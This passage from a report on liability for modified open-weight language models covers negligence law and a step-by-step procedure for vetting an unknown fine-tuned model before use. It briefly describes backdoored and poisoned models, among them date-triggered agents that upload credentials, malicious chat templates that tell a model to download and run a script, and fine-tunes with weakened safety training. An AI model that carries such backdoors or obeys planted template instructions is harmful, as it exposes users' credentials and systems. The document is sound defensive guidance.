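For most modified models in the US, responsibility therefore depends on ordinary negligence law. An injured person has to show that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. American judges have often approached reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

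B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a set of safety questions costs the app maker $500, and there is a 1% chance that lost safety training will cause a $200,000 injury. The expected loss is $2,000, so if the questions would reliably reveal the problem, skipping them is careless. Now suppose a thorough search for backdoors costs $20,000, one fine-tune in 10,000 is poisoned, and a poisoned one would cause $1 million of damage. The expected loss is only $100, so the app maker could reasonably skip the search. The figures are invented, but they show why a court might expect the safety questions and not the backdoor search.

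The app maker could point out that few companies test fine-tunes this way, which would help its case but not settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Hand held that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a reasonable precaution. Voluntary guidance can also work against a company, because it shows that the precaution was known.

The fine-tuner's liability is less certain. The fine-tuner could argue that it owed no duty to strangers who used a free model, or that the app maker should have tested its own product. The customer would reply that someone who trains a model to give repair advice can foresee that people will follow that advice.

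Negligence law usually doesn't compensate a business for purely financial losses, so companies have to protect themselves by contract. A company that pays for a fine-tune can require the supplier to name the base model, describe the training data, report test results and pay for losses if any of this information is false. The promise to pay gives little protection if the supplier is a small firm that can't cover the losses.

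A company that downloads a free model usually gets no warranty, because common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT provide the software "as is" and disclaim liability. These terms can limit what the company can recover from the fine-tuner, but they don't bind an injured customer, who never accepted them.

EU countries' own negligence and contract laws continue to apply alongside the Product Liability Directive. They matter most for business losses and for hobbyists whom the directive excludes. In 2022 the Commission proposed common rules for negligence claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, so outcomes can differ between countries.

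### Who should do the checking

Özcan and colleagues place much of the responsibility on the original developer. They want developers to release advanced models openly only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Their best argument is that nobody can recall the weights after release, so the developer has the last chance to prevent some kinds of misuse. Licences are a weak substitute. They mention allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence. But no test before release could have shown the developer that a particular firm would later train the model on home-repair manuals and weaken its warnings.

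The modifier knows much more about the change than others do. A fine-tuner has the training data and the exact base model, so it can run a before-and-after test more cheaply than anyone else. CoSAI, the industry group, wants everyone who modifies a model to sign the result, and the EU guidelines require modifiers who count as providers to document what they changed. Requirements on modifiers are hard to enforce. Many modifiers are hobbyists who would stop publishing if testing became expensive, and a malicious one would lie.

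Pillar Security has argued that platforms leave too much to their users, and Pallakonda and colleagues think a hub could compare uploads with their base models. One check by the hub could protect thousands of companies, but current methods would produce far more false alarms than real detections. The EU's Digital Services Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosting services to monitor what users upload. The Act protects a hosting service from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about, but the service can lose this protection if it learns of the content and doesn't act quickly. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many claims over other people's content, but it is uncertain whether courts would treat a model's weights as such content.

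The developers of LM Studio said that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. This view is most convincing when the user is a company building an app with the model. The company knows that people will ask the app about chemicals and can test for that, while the hub may know only that the model is about home repair. The company also earns money from the app and can decide not to sell it. But it usually knows least about where the model came from, and without the training data it may miss a backdoor however carefully it tests.

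The app maker should probably have the main legal responsibility towards customers, as it does under the Product Liability Directive. Customers can identify the app maker and can't be expected to trace a model through several anonymous accounts. The app maker shouldn't have to discover everything itself, though. The fine-tuner could easily name the base model, describe the data and publish a comparison of the two models' answers to standard safety questions. A fine-tuner who gives a model away has almost no legal reason to do this. But an app maker that may have to compensate injured customers has good reason to prefer fine-tunes that come with this information, which would give commercial fine-tuners a reason to supply it.

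## What a company can check before it uses a model

The laws that can make a company responsible for a modified model don't specify which tests to run. Microsoft and NVIDIA, the US standards agency NIST, and a group at the University of Glasgow have each proposed part of a checking procedure. Their proposals are voluntary, and none covers everything a company should do with a GGUF file from an unknown source, but together they cover most of what a workable procedure needs.

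### What the proposals ask for

Microsoft and NVIDIA released a joint white paper on 16 October 2026. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents it as help for companies that use open-weight models. According to Help Net Security, the white paper lists 30 types of risk in five groups, including cybersecurity, data protection and bias.

The paper's main advice on downloaded models is to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should first use a digital signature to confirm that it has the file the publisher released, and only then test the model, because test results apply only to the file tested. If a model is unsigned, the paper says to record its integrity as an open risk. This would probably apply to many community fine-tunes, so a company would still have to decide how much risk it can accept for a particular use.

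Microsoft and NVIDIA also advise companies to keep checking after deployment for new variants of a model, changes to its repository, new kinds of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. Retraining a model can take too long when a new threat appears, so they recommend controls that a company can update quickly, such as filters and access limits. Help Net Security does not mention any trial of this advice.

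NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts the agency's general rules for secure software to AI. It addresses organizations that develop models, build software on them or buy that software. It recommends that developers provide hashes or signatures for their models, sign any changes, and track the origins of each model and its derivatives. Companies that build on a model should consider poisoned training data and supply-chain attacks when they assess its risks. All three groups should document the parts of a model that secure practices don't cover.

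Booth and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in writing who does which task. This works with a commercial supplier, but a company that downloads a model from an anonymous account has nobody to make an agreement with. The profile also leaves out deployment and operation and covers only cybersecurity, so a fine-tuned model that no longer warns people about toxic gas falls largely outside it. NIST calls the profile a starting point, not a checklist. It describes what to do but leaves examples of how to do it for a possible later version, so it contains no fixed procedure to test.

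*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" that would check every model before a company's systems could train or run it. The publisher would supply signed claims tied to the model's hash. Some would describe the training, including the data, code and settings. Others would describe the release, including the file format, any code in the package, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions the model needs.

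The gate would verify these claims, scan the files, then allow, quarantine or block the model and record why. In an example from the paper, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The publisher or the team could then repackage it in a safer format or supply a signature. If the company also loads the model in an isolated environment and the model tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block it.

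Tan and colleagues report no results yet. They plan to test the gate on compromised software packages, malicious model files and backdoored models, and to measure coverage as the share of an attack's steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined every unsigned model could score very well on this measure without recognising a single backdoor, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless models will matter just as much. Most community fine-tunes would probably end up in quarantine, and a person would have to decide what to do with them.

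### A coding assistant from an unknown publisher

Suppose a software firm wants an AI assistant that can read and change its code. A programmer has found a promising 8-billion-parameter fine-tune on Hugging Face, but it comes as a 4-bit GGUF file from an account nobody at the firm knows.

Cost is one reason to consider an open-weight model. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. But *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, warns that companies that host such models themselves may have no provider to compensate them for harmful or inaccurate outputs.

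The firm could check the model in nine steps. The times below are rough estimates for an experienced engineer, not measurements.

| Step | Time | Who could do it once for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the exact version | 10 minutes | The hub, by warning users when a file changes |
| Check the hash and signature | 10 minutes | The hub, by verifying signatures and blocking known malicious files |
| Inspect the file and template | 1 hour | The hub, by approving the most common templates |
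| Confirm the base model | 2 hours | The hub, by testing the uploader's tag |
| Compare the weights | 12 hours | The hub or an outside auditor |
| Compare behaviour | 24 hours | An auditor for general safety questions, but only the firm for its own tasks |
| Limit permissions | 8 hours | Makers of coding assistants, through strict default settings |
| Record what remains unchecked | 30 minutes | An auditor, for most of the record |
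| Repeat after an update | 1 to 4 hours each time | A service that reports changes and newly found problems |

The first eight steps take about 48 hours, or $4,800 at $100 an hour. The two comparisons with the base model take up most of that time. Renting a graphics processor would add a little to the cost.

### Checking the files

Each version of a Hugging Face repository has its own identifier. A company should record the identifier of the version it reviews, save a copy of the files and install the model only from that copy. A company that had done this with a Mir2k model on 24 November would not have received the malicious template that the attackers added two days later.

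Waiting before using a new model would have helped even more. HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter within a day, and Hugging Face disabled both Mir2k models within about a week of their upload. A firm that waited two weeks before using any new version, and then checked that the repository was still online, would have avoided all three models. Two weeks would not have been long enough to avoid the nullifAI files, which had probably been on the hub for more than eight months. A waiting period takes almost no effort, but it works only if someone else examines the model in the meantime.

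Next, the firm should look for a signature and check the file's hash. OpenSSF describes its signing format as ready for adoption, but an unknown fine-tuner may well not use it. Without a signature, the firm can still compare the hash with those of known malicious files, which is how Cornelißen recognised the timdedid model on Ollama.

If a model appears to come from a well-known developer, the firm should follow a link from the developer's own website instead of searching the hub. This would have exposed both PoisonGPT and the fake Privacy Filter, even if the real developers had signed nothing.

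The firm should then inspect the package on an isolated computer before loading the model. It should read every script, check for data after the weights and compare the chat template with the base developer's version. Düzgün's GGUF Radar can do part of this work. If the fine-tune doesn't need a special template, the firm can use the base developer's.

These checks would have revealed the malicious content in all five GGUF repositories and the suspicious script in the fake Privacy Filter. Rejecting pickle files would have kept out the nullifAI models. The firm should run these checks even if the hub has already scanned the model. Researchers at the security company F5, quoted by Help Net Security, warn that a repository's scan doesn't guarantee safety.

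### Checking what the fine-tuner changed

The model's page probably names a base model, but the uploader may have named the wrong one. To check, the firm can convert the 4-bit weights back into ordinary numbers and measure how far they are from the weights of several possible base models. Rounding to 4 bits hides small changes made by fine-tuning, but it should hardly affect this test, because the weights of unrelated models differ by much more than rounding changes them.

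None of the known attacks relied on hiding the true base model, so this step would not have caught them. However, the next two steps would give misleading results if the firm compared the fine-tune with the wrong model. A hub could easily do this check for everyone. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main barrier to wider use of model-tracing tools is likely to be building them into distribution platforms.

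If the fine-tuner has also published unquantised weights in the safetensors format, the firm can make its own quantised copy instead of using the GGUF file. For a model this size, that should take less than an hour. It rules out changes made by anyone who repackaged the model. The new file will usually include the repository's chat template, though, so the firm still has to read the template.

The firm can also use the unquantised weights for the comparison methods described earlier. Diff Mining, for example, would list words that fine-tuning has made the model more likely to write. Programming terms would be normal for a coding model. Any other word would be a reason to write test prompts containing it, but would not prove that the model has a backdoor.

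This step takes a lot of work relative to what it has shown so far. None of the confirmed attacks changed the weights, and the methods have no reliable threshold for rejecting a model. A firm with little time could reasonably skip this step, provided it records that it did.

Testing the model on real work is more useful. The firm should give the same tasks to the fine-tune and the base model, with both quantised in the same way so that any differences come from the fine-tuning. It could use bugs that its programmers have already fixed, because it knows what good answers look like. It should also include requests that the assistant ought to refuse. Even 20 would probably reveal a serious loss of safety training.

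Testing the models on more coding tasks makes it easier to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose a code scanner finds a security flaw in 5% of the base model's answers and 15% of the fine-tune's. With 20 tasks, the firm would expect one flawed answer from the base and three from the fine-tune, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 tasks, it would expect 10 and 30, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 tests.

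The firm should include tasks that involve widely used software it depends on. An attacker who has never heard of the firm is more likely to target that software than the firm's private code. One such task would have exposed Mada's backdoor if the programmers had read the whole answer.

They should also record every command the assistant runs. An ordinary test in 2026 would have activated the date-triggered backdoor in the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built, but only a record of commands would have revealed that the agents were uploading credentials. Setting the test computer's clock a year or two ahead is an easy way to look for other date triggers. The tests would still miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger phrase, and probably the credential leak that ProjectDiscovery planted.

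Some of this testing is becoming easier to share. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA released a set of tools called Model Risk Bench on 1 December 2026. The tools combine the list of risks from the October guidance with tests and methods for training a model to do better on them. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has added the same list to its Safety Index, which compares models on harmful and legitimate requests. Testing both matters because a model that refused everything would look safe but be useless. The firm could run the general tests on the fine-tune and its base, but it would still need its own coding tasks.

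### Limiting the damage and keeping a record

A model can pass all these tests and still have a backdoor, so the firm should limit what the assistant can do. Tan and colleagues recommend giving a model only the permissions it needs, restricting its access to files and the network, and logging its activity centrally. The firm's assistant could work on a separate, password-free copy of one project. It could have no internet access by default and need a programmer's approval to run anything not on a short list of allowed commands.

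These permission limits would have made it hard for an assistant to follow the timdedid template's instruction to download and run a script. They would also have greatly reduced the harm from the credential leaks planted by ProjectDiscovery and by Pallakonda and colleagues. Limiting permissions is probably the most valuable step for a model with access to files, because it works even when nobody knows what is wrong with the weights.

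A restricted environment does not protect against bad code that a programmer accepts. Paxton-Fear's model wrote code with a security flaw, and that flaw would leave the environment with the finished program. The firm therefore still needs people and code scanners to review the assistant's work.

The firm should then record what it checked and what it couldn't. An entry might state that the model had no signature, that its weights matched the named base model and that nobody at the firm had seen the training data. It should include the version and the hash of every file, the test results, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk. The record prevents nothing by itself, but when Düzgün published the hashes of malicious files in November, a company with such a record could have found out within minutes whether it had installed one of them.

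When the fine-tuner releases an update, the firm should compare the hashes first. If only the template has changed, the firm can read the new template and repeat a few tests. If the weights have changed, it should treat the update as a new model and repeat the comparisons. The firm also has to watch for warnings about the version it already uses. Microsoft and NVIDIA point out that attackers may learn of a newly reported problem at the same time as companies, so a yearly review would be too slow.

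### Objections to making these checks normal

Many users can't spend 48 hours checking a model. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, told Cybernews that businesses must make sure the systems they deploy are secure. That is a reasonable demand to make of a bank with 2,000 engineers, but it is harder to meet for a shop owner who has installed a model on a laptop.

A shorter version of the procedure would leave out the comparisons with the base model. The remaining steps are fixing the version, checking the hash, inspecting the files, limiting permissions and keeping a record. They take about ten hours, mostly spent on permissions, and are the most effective steps against the attacks that criminals have actually used. A company that can't do this much can use the original developer's release instead of a stranger's fine-tune and give the model no access to files or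 the internet.

Shared audit reports could reduce the work further. An auditor would test a fine-tune once, sign the results and tie them to the model's hash. The report should say which base model the auditor compared the fine-tune with, which tests the auditor ran on both, what the audit left out and who paid for it. The report would not automatically cover a quantised copy, but a user could quantise the audited weights themselves. Auditors will probably start with popular models, so the firm in the example would still have to do most of the work on a little-known fine-tune.

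These requirements might also drive out small publishers. In a July 2026 letter, Microsoft and other companies argued that open models let many researchers and developers find vulnerabilities and improve safeguards. Independent developers publish a large share of the models people download. If hubs demanded every claim on Tan and colleagues' list, many hobbyists would give up, and people who only quantise models wouldn't know how the original developers had trained them.

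It would be better to expect companies that use models to do the checks, and to ask less of publishers. In well under an hour, a hobbyist can name the exact base model, upload the unquantised weights and sign the files with an existing account. These steps would make nearly all of a company's checks easier. Small publishers could still lose users, because a company in a hurry may choose a familiar name over a better model from an unknown account. Hubs could reduce this disadvantage by signing and checking files automatically during upload.

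The objection that scans create false confidence is harder to answer. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft checks prominent models in its catalogue but warns that no scan can detect every malicious action. Users may still treat a scan as settling whether a model is safe. In *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, Ng (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum whether a model was unsafe to use because it hadn't been scanned. Ng works for Microsoft, so customers who know less about the catalogue could easily have the same question.

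A simple calculation shows how little a pass may mean. Suppose one fine-tune in 1,000 is poisoned, and a check misses 43.8% of bad models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, like the auditing agent tested by Egler and colleagues. The chance that a model is poisoned even though it passed is:

(0.001 × 0.438) / (0.001 × 0.438 + 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00044

This is about one in 2,300, so passing the check a little more than halves the risk. If the firm responded by giving the assistant access to more systems, so that a successful attack could do three times as much damage, the expected harm would be about a third higher than if the firm had never run the check. An audit report should therefore list its tests and their known error rates instead of declaring a model safe, and the firm should not loosen the assistant's permissions after a pass.
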